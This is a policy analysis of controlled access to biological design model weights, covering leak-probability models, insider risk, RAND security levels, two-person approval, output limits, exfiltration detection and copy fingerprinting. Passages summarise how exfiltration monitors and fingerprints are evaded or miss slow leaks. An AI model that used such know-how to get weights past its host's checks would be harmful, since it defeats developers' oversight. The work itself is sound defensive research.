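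The first public leak of model weights does nearly all the damage, because a second leak only adds another copy of a file that strangers can already get. Suppose n people have access, each has an independent probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, and the first leak does harm L while later ones do none. The expected harm in a year is then L(1 − (1 − p)^n). As n grows, this rises quickly at first, then flattens as it approaches L.

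The table shows both kinds of loss for one year, with p = 0.001 and a loss of 10,000 units per harmful leak. The two resources would not do equal harm, but using the same number makes it easier to see how the losses grow.

| Users | Expected loss from data | Expected loss from weights | Loss added by the next user of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 952 | 9.0 |
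| 1,000 | 10,000 | 6,323 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 9,933 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | Almost nothing |

For small groups, the two columns are nearly the same. But each new user of the data always adds 10 units of expected loss, so the custodian can judge applicants one at a time and approve anyone whose research is worth more than that. A model developer can't do this because the risk each new user adds depends on how many others already have access. The first few users add the most risk, and the 5,001st adds very little, since one of the others has probably leaked the model already.

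Losses from leaked data, like those from leaked weights, level off once most of the dataset is public, because a second leak of the same medical records exposes the same people. Assuming that losses grow steadily with each leak is reasonable while most leaks involve different parts of the dataset. A second leak of weights can also add losses if the developer has given users a more capable version since the first.

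### None or everyone

Suppose each user gains one unit a year from having a copy of the weights. Ten users gain 10 units in total, but the expected loss is about 100, so approving them does about 90 units of net harm. With 1,000 users, the net result is about −5,300. It reaches its lowest point, about −6,700, at roughly 2,300 users and then improves. At 10,000 users the gains and losses are about equal, and at 20,000 the net result is about +10,000.

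If everyone gains the same amount, the best number of users is either zero or as many as possible. Each additional user brings the same benefit as the last but adds less risk, so if approving one more person is worthwhile, approving the next is even more so.

Approving everyone amounts to publishing the model. With 20,000 users, a leak within the year is almost certain, so vetting them achieves nothing. Approving nobody rules out only downloads, and researchers could still use a hosted version.

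The choice between them depends partly on how many people have a use for the weights. If only 5,000 researchers do, approving them all gives a net result of about −4,900, so the developer should approve none. Many thousands of biologists want to predict the structures of proteins, but far fewer need a model of dangerous viruses. The models that would do the most harm if leaked therefore probably have too few users to justify publication.

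All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured L for a biological model, and a loss worth only 10,000 researchers' annual gains is very mild for a tool that might help someone start an epidemic. If L were a million, a developer would need about a million users before publication broke even. The benefit must also count only what users gain from a copy beyond what hosted access gives them. Toh and Jain list private use, customisation, reproducible research and independent auditing among the advantages of open weights, but a good host could provide some of these without giving anyone the file.

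There are two main ways to justify a small group. The simpler is to find users who gain far more than everyone else. Suppose ten laboratories working on a vaccine would each gain 100 units from a copy, while the other 4,990 interested researchers would gain one unit each. Approving only the ten gives a net benefit of about 900. An eleventh user would add one unit of benefit and 9.9 units of expected loss, and approving all 5,000 would produce a net loss of about 3,900. This result depends on the number of other researchers, and with 20,000 interested, publication would again have the greater net benefit.

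This example suggests a stricter test than Özcan and colleagues' requirement of a clear scientific benefit. The developer should ask what each applicant would gain from having the weights, because a model can be very useful to science even if most of its users have little need for their own copy.

The other way is to lower the leak rate. The first user is worth approving if their benefit exceeds pL. With a benefit of one unit and a loss of 10,000, p must be below 0.0001. At half that rate, 1,000 users would gain 1,000 units against an expected loss of about 490. A developer that could get only its ten most careful applicants down to this rate might reasonably approve them and nobody else, even if they would benefit no more than other applicants. The none-or-everyone result therefore holds only if users have equal leak rates as well as equal benefits.

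### When users are neither independent nor alike

Users who work together do not leak independently. If five colleagues keep the weights on the same server, one break-in can expose all five copies in a single incident. At p = 0.001, 500 people who leak independently have a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year. If they work in 100 laboratories of five, and everyone in a laboratory leaks together or not at all, the chance is only 9.5%. For a given average leak rate, clustering therefore helps the developer, because leaks are concentrated in fewer years and more years pass without one.

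Collaboration does more harm by giving access to people the developer doesn't know about. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes limits on downloadable models as unreliable for this reason. Researchers know each other, and the organisation that released the model can't fully monitor whether they share screens, passwords or the weights. If every approved user lets in one colleague who is equally likely to leak, n, the number of people with access, is twice the number on the developer's list. The paper says restricting access is still worthwhile because it makes sharing harder.

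Leak rates also vary from person to person. If 95 of 100 users have an annual leak rate of 0.0001 and the other five have a rate of 0.01, the chance of a leak in a year is 5.8%, and the five careless users account for more than four-fifths of it. Removing them would bring the chance below 1%, while removing 50 of the careful users would barely change it. A developer that can identify its riskiest users therefore reduces the risk far more by refusing them than by admitting fewer people overall, although careless researchers may look the same as careful ones on an application form.

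Whether users leak a model depends on their incentives as well as their character. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", under which a secret is hard to keep if the people who know it have a lot to gain from revealing it and little to lose. If a model becomes commercially valuable, the same users will have more to gain from leaking it than when they applied. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify as more people gain access. If users know this, they may feel they have less to lose in a larger group. In that case p would rise with n, and the formula would underestimate the risk for large groups.

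The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls his process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept a secret for four years is as likely to reveal it in the fifth as in the first. But researchers with model weights probably have riskier periods, such as when they publish their code with a paper or leave for another job.

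A developer can misjudge the risk even more by ignoring its uncertainty about p. Suppose it has 100 users and thinks the leak rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.01. If it picks a value in the middle, 0.001, it gets a 9.5% chance of a leak within a year. But if the true rate is equally likely to be at either end of the range, the chance is 1% in one case and 63% in the other. The average is 32%, about three times the developer's estimate.

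Some leaks never become public. The people selling UK Biobank data advertised openly, but someone with access to a restricted model could approach a single buyer who had good reason to keep the sale secret. The expected harm from private sales does not follow the flattening curve, because a second buyer may be a different group with its own plans. It keeps growing with the number of users until a public leak makes the model available to everyone.

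Private sales of the weights matter most to a developer with a small, careful group of users, since a large group will probably leak the model publicly before long. If each user were as likely to sell the weights privately as to leak them publicly, and the developer wanted to avoid both, the limit at p = 0.001 would fall from ten users to five. A private sale could even be worse than a public leak for a while, because the only outsider with the model would have gone to some trouble to get it, and nobody else would know to prepare.

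### Leaks by people who mean well

Some users might publish the weights because they believe it is right. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member acts only if they think the step would do more good than harm, but their judgments contain errors. If the step is in fact harmful, it takes only one overoptimistic person to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

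In a group of N people, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance of wrongly thinking the step is beneficial. The same formula gives the chance of a leak in a single year. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of it (one standard deviation). Each person then has a 16% chance of making the mistake, and among four people there is about a 50% chance that at least one does.

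In the late 1970s, only about four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that in biology too, "just one well-meaning scientist" can irretrievably release dangerous technical information. An approved researcher might likewise publish a model's weights because they think the restrictions are delaying vaccines or shutting out scientists in poorer countries.

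In this model, people are more likely to act when the danger is open to dispute. If the harm were three times the typical error, only 0.13% of people would misjudge it, and a group of 100 would have a 13% chance of including at least one person who did. With the smaller harm in the original example, a group of 100 would almost certainly include one. Since experts disagree about how dangerous biological design models are, a developer should expect some of its users to think the restrictions are a mistake.

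Using 16% as a leak rate would be wrong, though. The agents Bostrom and colleagues describe face no penalties, while a researcher who publishes restricted weights could lose their job and their access to other resources. Researchers also read the same papers and discuss them, so their errors are not independent. Someone who has decided against publishing may not reconsider every year, so multiplying by t would be a mistake. The curse also doesn't cover carelessness, theft or sales for money, which caused most of the leaks described so far.

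Where the unilateralist's curse does apply, it calls for different remedies. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone should do so only if the benefits seem well above zero, and that the bar should rise with the size of the group. They also suggest deferring to existing rules or to a majority vote. A licence that forbids sharing is one such rule. A developer could add a formal way for users to argue for wider release, so that those who disagree with the restrictions have an alternative to breaking them.

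Bostrom and colleagues raise the Pentagon Papers as an objection to their own proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. But Ellsberg had to release documents because the public needed to know what was in them. A researcher who thinks a developer is hiding a model's dangers can tell a regulator or a journalist what the model does without publishing the weights.

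## Controls on insiders who can reach the weights

At a leak rate of 0.001, a developer that accepts a 5% chance of a leak over five years can give copies of the weights to only ten people. Better vetting might lower the leak rate somewhat, but the developer can gain much more by changing what users can do. Controls on insiders can affect who gets access, whether users hold a copy, how easily a copy can leave the machines that store it, and whether anyone can identify the leaker.

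| Control | Carelessness | Deliberate breach | Borrowed account | Theft | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions vouch for users | Little effect | Keeps out some people | Little effect | No effect | Before a leak |
| Hosted access | Users have no file to lose | Users have no file to sell | The borrower can send queries but not take the weights | Leaves only the host to rob | Before a leak |
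| Two-person approval, data limits and output checks | Catch most mistakes | Stop most people who act alone | One password is not enough | Slow the thief down | Before or during a leak |
| Marked copies | Slight deterrent | Deterrent | May point to the wrong person | May point to the victim | After a leak, apart from deterrence |

Punishment, like marking, can't undo a leak. A court or a university can penalise someone who leaks a model, and this may deter others, but deterrence does little about carelessness, which seems to cause most leaks of genomic data. People who don't expect to leak anything have no reason to think about the penalty.

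### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

NTI's plan leaves the developer to check each applicant. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that universities, companies and other research institutions do most of that work. No software can reliably identify which new protein designs are dangerous, so they argue that a host should also ask whether it trusts the person who requested the design, much as banks must verify their clients' identities under "know your customer" rules.

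Under the proposal, a researcher applies through their institution. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, judges whether the planned use is legitimate, and checks that the person is not on a government exclusion list, such as a sanctions list. It then vouches for the researcher to the host, which keeps a list of institutions it trusts. The host can ask more of institutions when the model is riskier. It might ask little for a small protein model, but offer a model that designs whole genomes only to institutions with a proven record of oversight. Institutions can also sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars, and if none is willing to sponsor someone, that is also useful information for the host.

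Vouching is the first of three layers. The host also screens the model's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens and watches each user's behaviour over time. If a vaccine researcher generates sequences that look like influenza proteins, a reviewer can see that this fits the project and let the work continue. The reviewer would question the same output from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria. Only a person, not the software, could suspend a user. Hosts would share their lists of expelled users and institutions, so that someone who lost access to one model could not simply move to another.

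A university knows its own staff better than a developer reading an application form does. It can notice that a postdoc has left or that a project doesn't exist. The US select agent programme is also a precedent, since the government decides who is barred from handling dangerous pathogens and institutions control day-to-day access.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their system would miss a state that set up a front institution to vouch for its own people, or a researcher with a genuine post who misused a model slowly enough to look normal. They concede that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders. Vouching also does little to prevent carelessness, because a head of department rarely knows how a postdoc organises their files. UK Biobank already made institutions answer for the researchers they registered, yet at least two of the people who offered its data for sale worked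 at approved hospitals.

The threat of suspending a whole institution gives a university good reason to supervise its researchers, but it could also discourage the university from reporting a leak that the developer hasn't discovered. A developer that relies on institutions should probably be more lenient with those that quickly report their own leaks than with those whose leaks it has to discover itself.

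The larger problem for download access is that two of the three layers work only when the model is hosted. Feldman and colleagues say their framework cannot control models that people run locally. A developer that adopted it for downloads would keep only the vouching layer.

People can also change after they join. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that every six months developers screen employees who can reach the weights, and that they train those employees' colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. A university could train its laboratory staff to report such behaviour too, though they can only report what they happen to see.

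### Keeping the weights with the host

A user who never receives the weights cannot leak them. This is why hosted access changes the problem more than any improvement in vetting.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a large working example. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's language model for biology and drug discovery. It is broader than a typical biological design model but does some of the same tasks. In one test on unpublished RNA sequences, OpenAI compared it with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at generating new sequences.

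OpenAI launched the model on 16 April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States, and on 11 September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. Those users reach the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, or an API, none of which gives them the weights.

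OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a separate programme in which the company pays for access for developers building defences against epidemics. The company has also extended access to some US government and allied partners and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. A developer might be most tempted to make an exception for users like these and send them a copy of the weights, but OpenAI is serving them without doing so.

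If a student at an approved company borrows a colleague's password for a hosted model, the host can close the account once it notices, and the student keeps only the answers already received. A careless user might publish a transcript by mistake, but cannot publish the model.

Users can still do harm through hosted access, because a single answer could be dangerous and, like a leaked file, cannot be recalled. Vetting is therefore still useful, but its purpose changes to helping the host decide what the model should answer for each user. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, was already letting some users reach models without the classifiers that normally restrict their output, after staff had checked each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security.

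Hosting also protects weights better than it protects data, because a user can ask a model for a protein design without seeing any weights, while an analyst usually has to see at least some of the data and can write down what is on the screen. After the UK Biobank sales, a letter to *Nature* argued that vetting institutions and researchers was not enough and that analysing data remotely would reduce the risk of breaches. But according to the summary in Open Access Tracking Project's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), the letter warned that remote access cannot fully prevent authorised users from misusing data.

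### What scientists lose without a copy

Researchers who cannot get the weights lose some of their freedom to train the model further, inspect it and reproduce results. How much they lose depends on what the host provides instead.

Further training is the easiest of these to replace, because some hosts already offer it as a service. RAND describes a more flexible arrangement in which trusted researchers send inputs to the model, receive the outputs of its final layer, and send back corrections that the host uses to update the weights. This lets them try training methods that a standard service might not offer. But the host has to receive data that a company may want to keep secret or that a hospital may have no right to share. A laboratory with unpublished measurements might reasonably refuse to send them.

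Full access to the weights is harder to replace when researchers need to inspect a model. Those who want to know why it makes a prediction often study its internal calculations, and some want to change individual weights to see what happens. RAND acknowledges that popular software for this work requires full access to the weights, which would break its proposed rules for keeping insiders from copying them. A secure research environment can let researchers do much of this work, but only within limits that someone else sets, and an auditor may not want to depend on the company whose model they are auditing.

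Results from hosted models are hard to reproduce mainly because hosts replace the models, whereas a downloaded file does not change. OpenAI promises eligible organisations the latest Rosalind models as they come out, which helps drug discovery but not someone who wants to repeat a three-year-old analysis on the original model. A host could fix this by keeping old versions running under permanent names, or by giving copies to an independent archive with equally strict controls. Journals could require such a commitment before publishing work that depends on a hosted model.

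These losses are serious, but none of them shows that a researcher needs to own a copy of the weights. Most of this work requires only temporary, controlled access to them at a site the researcher does not control. The strongest remaining case for a download is a laboratory that cannot send its data to any outside host, but the developer could ask even that laboratory to run the model on a sealed machine.

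### How RAND's security levels treat insiders

The host's engineers and some researchers will need to work directly with the weights. RAND's 2024 report is the best-known guide to protecting weights from such people. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and sorted the protections into five levels by which attackers they should usually stop.

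| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; records of all sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Insiders, criminal syndicates and industrial spies | No direct reading of the weights; approval by several people; repeated staff screening |
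| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate machines for the weights, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND warns that SL2 leaves them out, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Under SL3, even authorised users may not read the weights directly and must use an interface that makes copying difficult, so an ordinary download breaks this rule. NIH requires users of its genomic data to meet NIST SP 800-171, but a university that meets this standard satisfies only one of the items on RAND's list for SL3 by doing so.

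RAND describes three kinds of interface that would satisfy SL3. Researchers can call a small set of functions that the security team has checked. They can run any code on a machine with tightly limited output. Or they can work freely in an isolated room, on computers with no outside connection, where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the machine with limited output, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 make copies of the weights.

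The experts disagreed strongly about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some said weights could not be secure unless it fell to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or impossible. At a leak rate of 0.001 per person per year, 20 people who can each copy the weights give a 9.5% chance of a leak over five years. That supports the stricter experts, unless something prevents those 20 from acting alone.

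RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps these levels, renames them "weight security levels" and adds a parallel set for the know-how behind AI systems. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and can leak in a short conversation. A host that protects its weights perfectly may still lose its lead early if an employee tells a competitor how the company trained the model.

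In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the highest security level, impossible to achieve at the time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with the aim of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", closed parts of an already isolated network that run only approved code. Training, fine-tuning and inspection of the model's internals would all happen inside an enclave. The draft is for companies worried about the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, and few biological developers could follow it. But it shows that security engineers expect people to do advanced research on a model without ever taking it out of the enclave.

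### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying the weights or changing the code that protects them without a colleague's consent. RAND asks for at least two approvals for changes to sensitive code. It also asks that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each copy of the full weights. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to its model weights.

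Requiring a second person's approval helps prevent leaks through three of the four routes. A careless engineer cannot put the weights in the wrong place unless someone else agrees, a dishonest one needs an accomplice, and someone else's password is not enough by itself. The requirement does less against a thief who breaks into the system and bypasses the approval step.

Suppose 20 people can request a copy of the weights, and each has a 0.001 chance per year of trying to leak them. If they could act alone, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 2%. If a leak needs two willing people, and their decisions are independent, there are 190 possible pairs and the chance falls to about 0.02%. That estimate is too low, because colleagues influence each other and busy people approve requests without reading them. If the second person approves one bad request in ten, the chance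 is about 0.2%, still a tenth of what it would be if people could act alone. A developer can measure how often its staff approve bad requests by sending them fake ones.

Two-person approval is much harder to apply to a download. The developer could require two signatures before it sends the file, but once the file is on a laboratory's computer, the laboratory decides whether anyone needs permission to copy it.

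### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data caps how much can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The limit does not depend on recognising a bad user, so it works equally well against an impostor, a dishonest employee and an engineer who makes a mistake. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" in 2025, and the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about whether such limits work without hindering legitimate use.

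In one of RAND's examples, a server sends out at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. At that rate, stealing the 80 GB model would take about 23 years, compared with 11 minutes over a fast connection. Since leaked weights matter mainly during the lead time, T, a limit that makes the theft take longer than T is nearly as useful as one that prevents it.

A developer can use this to calculate its own limit. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief might be able to use a reduced copy. The 80 GB model then counts as 8 GB. If its lead is two years, the server should send out no more than 4 GB a year, or about 460 KB an hour, to all users combined.

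A limit of 400 KB an hour would still leave biologists room for about 1,300 protein designs, since a protein of 300 amino acids takes up about 300 bytes as plain text. A predicted structure lists the position of every atom and takes up roughly 200 KB, so only two would fit. A strict limit would therefore suit a model that proposes sequences better than one that predicts structures.

The limits work much less well for small models. A specialised model with 500 million parameters might fill only 1 GB. With the same two-year lead, the same calculation allows about 6 KB an hour, or 19 protein sequences an hour shared among everyone. RAND warns that its approach may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. That may well happen first in biology, where purpose-built tools often beat large general ones. For a small model, the developer should limit outside researchers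 to checked functions or an isolated room.

RAND's figures also need adjusting for biological models. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with no more than 50 accounts. The combined quotas would come to 50 GB a month, which is reasonable for a language model of a terabyte or more but is over half of the 80 GB model.

### Checking what leaves

In addition to a limit on how much data leaves, an output check controls which data leaves. UK Biobank had no such check when people exported participants' records disguised as results. Model weights should be easier for inspectors to recognise than medical records, because a few rows about patients look much like a table of results, while a file of several gigabytes of numbers does not. The check is most useful for people who take files out of a secure research environment, and it should also cover any model they have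 fine-tuned.

An ordinary hosted service sends too many answers for anyone to read them all, so researchers are developing automatic checks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining them with limits on outgoing data, strong identity checks for users with special privileges, and a way to revoke access quickly. It also proposes that the server send messages only in reply to outside requests.

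*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method for detecting when someone is smuggling data out through a model's answers. The host can run the method after every answer and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, which matters because a host will soon switch off a system that keeps accusing honest users. The method quickly detected some kinds of leak in all four models tested, but missed some very slow ones within the 250 answers it examined. It cannot close the channel altogether, because a server that answers questions has to send something out. A slow leak of a large model might take longer than the lead time, but a small model would again have less protection.

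### Marking each user's copy

If a developer does send out copies, it can mark each one with small changes that do not noticeably affect the model's work. For example, it can train each copy to give a different unusual answer to a secret question. The developer records which laboratory received which mark, and if a copy turns up in public, tests it for these marks.

Each recipient's copy of the weights needs a different mark. *EmbTracker* (2026), a study of models that several organisations train together, points out that a single shared mark can prove that a leaked model belongs to the group but not which member leaked it. A developer that gave a hundred laboratories copies with the same mark would probably learn nothing new from it, because the mark would show only that one of them was responsible.

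Recent tests cast doubt on these marks, some of which do not survive normal use. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that one earlier scheme became almost undetectable after ordinary further training on between 6,000 and 52,000 examples, and that another disappeared from some models. *EverTracer*'s own scheme did much better in the same tests, though its developers ran them. The loss of marks during further training matters a great deal for vetted downloads, because many researchers want the weights in order to train the model further, and an honest laboratory could erase its mark without knowing that it had one.

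Marks do worse against people who want to avoid detection. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent schemes against attempts to evade detection, and eight failed completely. *BlackCATT* (2026) says that standard marks are inherently weak when several recipients work together. For models that outsiders can only query, it describes earlier attempts to solve this problem as proofs of concept.

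Nasery and colleagues assumed that the owner could only send questions to a suspicious model run by someone else. A developer whose weights appeared on a public website could download and examine them, which would give it more evidence. Nearly all this research also concerns language models, and marks may last longer or shorter in a protein model. Still, a developer that chose download access because it expected to trace any leak would be relying on a technique that often fails.

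Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy that leaked. It can trace the weights to an approved laboratory, but it cannot show whether a thief stole them or which of five colleagues leaked them.

By tracing leaks to laboratories, a developer can learn which kinds of user leak and how often, and use this to estimate p for its next model. It can also suspend the laboratory responsible before sending it anything else. This may be a better reason to mark copies than deterrence, though the developer gets the information only after a model has leaked.

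*Securing the Language of Life* (2025) presents a way to mark DNA sequences generated by a model such as Evo so that the mark also appears in the protein the DNA encodes. This could help an investigator trace a design to a particular model. It would not show who leaked the model, and someone with a leaked copy would have no reason to leave the marking on.

### Whether hosting only moves the risk

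The main objection to hosted access is that the weights still exist somewhere. The host's engineers can reach them, hackers can attack its systems, and a foreign intelligence service knows which company to target. On this view, hosting only shifts the developer's trust from a hundred laboratories to a single organisation.

The developer has to trust the organisation hosting the weights whether or not laboratories can download them. If the host sends a hundred copies to laboratories, it still keeps the original, which its own staff could leak, so the downloads add to that risk.

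Suppose 20 employees can copy the weights, and the hundred laboratories have 500 approved researchers in total. The table uses the same leak rate of 0.001 a year for each person and leaves out the effect of two-person approval.

| Who can leak a full copy | People | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's staff only | 20 | 2% | 9.5% |
| Host's staff and approved laboratories | 520 | 41% | 93% |

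The 20 employees would pose as much risk as the 500 researchers only if each of them were about 25 times as likely to leak the weights. Each employee is probably less likely to leak them than a researcher is, because an employer can impose controls on 20 of its own staff that no developer could impose on 500 people at a hundred universities. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels of sensitivity, with interviews of the employee and their referees at the top two, and require two people to be present in the most secure areas. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. A university would probably refuse to apply any of these measures to its postdocs.

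Keeping copies of the weights at several laboratories makes a leak more likely, even though it protects against losing them all in one disaster. The first public leak does nearly all the damage, and a thief only has to defeat the laboratory with the worst security. RAND similarly warns that weights in a system with excellent protection can still be stolen if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

The objection is strongest for theft by a powerful state. A hosted model has to be reachable online, and in 2024 RAND did not think standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Hosting is therefore riskier than locking the weights in an isolated room and giving nobody access. But it is no riskier than allowing downloads, because most university laboratories would be easier for such a state to steal from than a specialist host, and the state could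 choose among a hundred of them.

An academic group that hosts its model on an ordinary departmental server, where three people know the administrator's password, may be no safer than some of the laboratories it would otherwise send copies to. Such a group would do better to give the weights to an organisation that meets something like SL3 and then delete its own copy, including the backups.

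## When vetting is worth its cost

Vetting and secure hosting cost money and keep honest researchers waiting. A developer with a possibly dangerous model could avoid most of this expense and delay by publishing the weights. It could instead send copies to vetted users, let vetted users query a hosted version, or train a version without the most dangerous data and publish that.

Vetting limits access only until someone else openly releases an equivalent model, so its value depends on how long that takes and what people do in the meantime.

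### How much time vetted downloads buy

Suppose n users each have a leak rate of p, so that leaks arrive at an average rate of np a year. With 100 users and p = 0.001, that means one leak per decade. The chance that nobody has leaked the weights by time t is e^(−npt), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not the tolerated chance of a leak as before. Adding up this chance over the whole lead time, T, gives the average time that strangers go without the model. Dividing by T turns it into the share of the lead time that the developer keeps:

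(1 − e^(−npT)) / (npT)

The table uses p = 0.001 and a lead time of two years, or 104 weeks.

| Users with a copy | Chance of a leak within two years | Share of lead time preserved | Weeks preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 99% | 103 |
| 100 | 18% | 91% | 94 |
| 500 | 63% | 63% | 66 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 43% | 45 |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 10 |

Granting access to a hundred users looks much safer when judged by the lead time preserved than by a 5% limit on the chance of a leak. The chance that at least one of them leaks the model is 18%, but on average 91% of the lead time is preserved, because usually nobody leaks it, and when somebody does, about half the lead time has passed on average.

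The average is a good guide if harm builds up the longer strangers have the model. But a developer who fears that a single misuse soon after a leak could start an epidemic should look at the 18% instead, because the average is a poor guide to that risk.

With 5,000 users, a much longer lead would not help. Together they would cause about five leaks a year, so the first would come after about ten weeks on average, whether the lead was two years or ten.

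These results depend on a leak rate that nobody has measured for models. Across most of the range that the genomic record suggested, from 0.0001 to 0.01, limiting access to 100 users preserves between 43% and 99% of the two years. Limiting it to 5,000 users preserves between about a week and 15 months. Former users who kept a copy also count towards n.

A host can accept more users without losing lead time, because users never hold the weights. If 20 employees can copy the weights and each has a leak rate of 0.001, the host preserves 98% of the lead time, whether it serves 100 researchers or 5,000.

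### What people can do with the time

A delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) call the period between a developer noticing a worrying capability and the public getting it the "embargo window". Their template is a cybersecurity project in which Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and first gave it to roughly 50 partners. By Anthropic's account, the partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. They could start fixing them before attackers had the same tool.

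DNA companies could use such a window to test and update their screening against a new model's designs, and public health laboratories could check that their diagnostic tests still work. This usually takes longer than patching software. A White House executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that lets the US government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme covers cybersecurity, and Benjamin Trump and colleagues consider 30 days a poor guide for biology, where assessing a model's risks may take weeks or months. The ten weeks left with 5,000 users might therefore be enough to find a problem but not to fix it.

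They also warn that a developer can use a pause to keep competitors out. To prevent this, they want a written account, made when the pause begins, of what caused the concern, what evidence would justify release and who will decide. A developer that cannot say what evidence would change its decision is probably not delaying for security reasons.

### What vetting costs

Checking applicants takes staff time, and the work needed for each week of delay rises steeply with the number of users. If one check takes a working day, vetting 100 users takes 100 days and preserves 94 weeks of delay, or about one day's work per week. Vetting 5,000 users takes 5,000 days and preserves ten weeks, or about 480 days' work per week. A registration form takes far less work, and many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought it would hardly burden users, but they had low-risk models in mind.

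The interviews also show that vetting would be harder for small organisations than for US national laboratories. One small organisation, which had built a tool for testing DNA companies' screening, expected to spend time on every applicant and possibly to pay lawyers to draft agreements and deal with export controls. A small foundation that shares biological datasets had already spent considerable time and legal fees on its access rules, and it also had to pay for hosting. Staff at the national laboratories did not expect these difficulties because they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures.

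Some interviewees doubted that foreign researchers would be able to use a platform run by the US government, which weakens the case for having a national laboratory host everyone else's models. One interviewee said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Restricting a model can also make results from it harder to publish. Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share their data and tools openly, and several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. One group at a national laboratory had built a detailed model of how epidemics might unfold in the United States. Only federal agencies may use the model, and the group found that few journals would accept results from a model it could not release.

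Academic careers also depend on openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (Turner, 2026) draws on the author's experience with university promotion committees, which took years to give credit for open-source software. Turner expects most of them to give little credit for a model released under managed access, and adds that an academic group would also have to maintain the hosted service for years. Funders could pay for the hosting, but they could not easily change what promotion committees value. Journals have more influence because they could agree to publish work on a restricted model if reviewers can examine it. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals support their own access platforms.

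### How long researchers wait

Genomic data schemes give some idea of the delays vetting can cause. Treehouse, a childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares data from a child's tumour with data from thousands of others, most of it from public repositories. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes how long Treehouse staff waited for permission to use the repository data.

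| Scheme | Waiting time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Treehouse's applications to several repositories | 2–3 months on average if straightforward, up to 6 if complicated | One team's experience |
| St. Jude Cloud, a platform for children's cancer data | 12 months | A single request by Treehouse |
| Netherlands Cancer Institute | 4–6 weeks for a first reply, 4–6 months in total | Published estimate |
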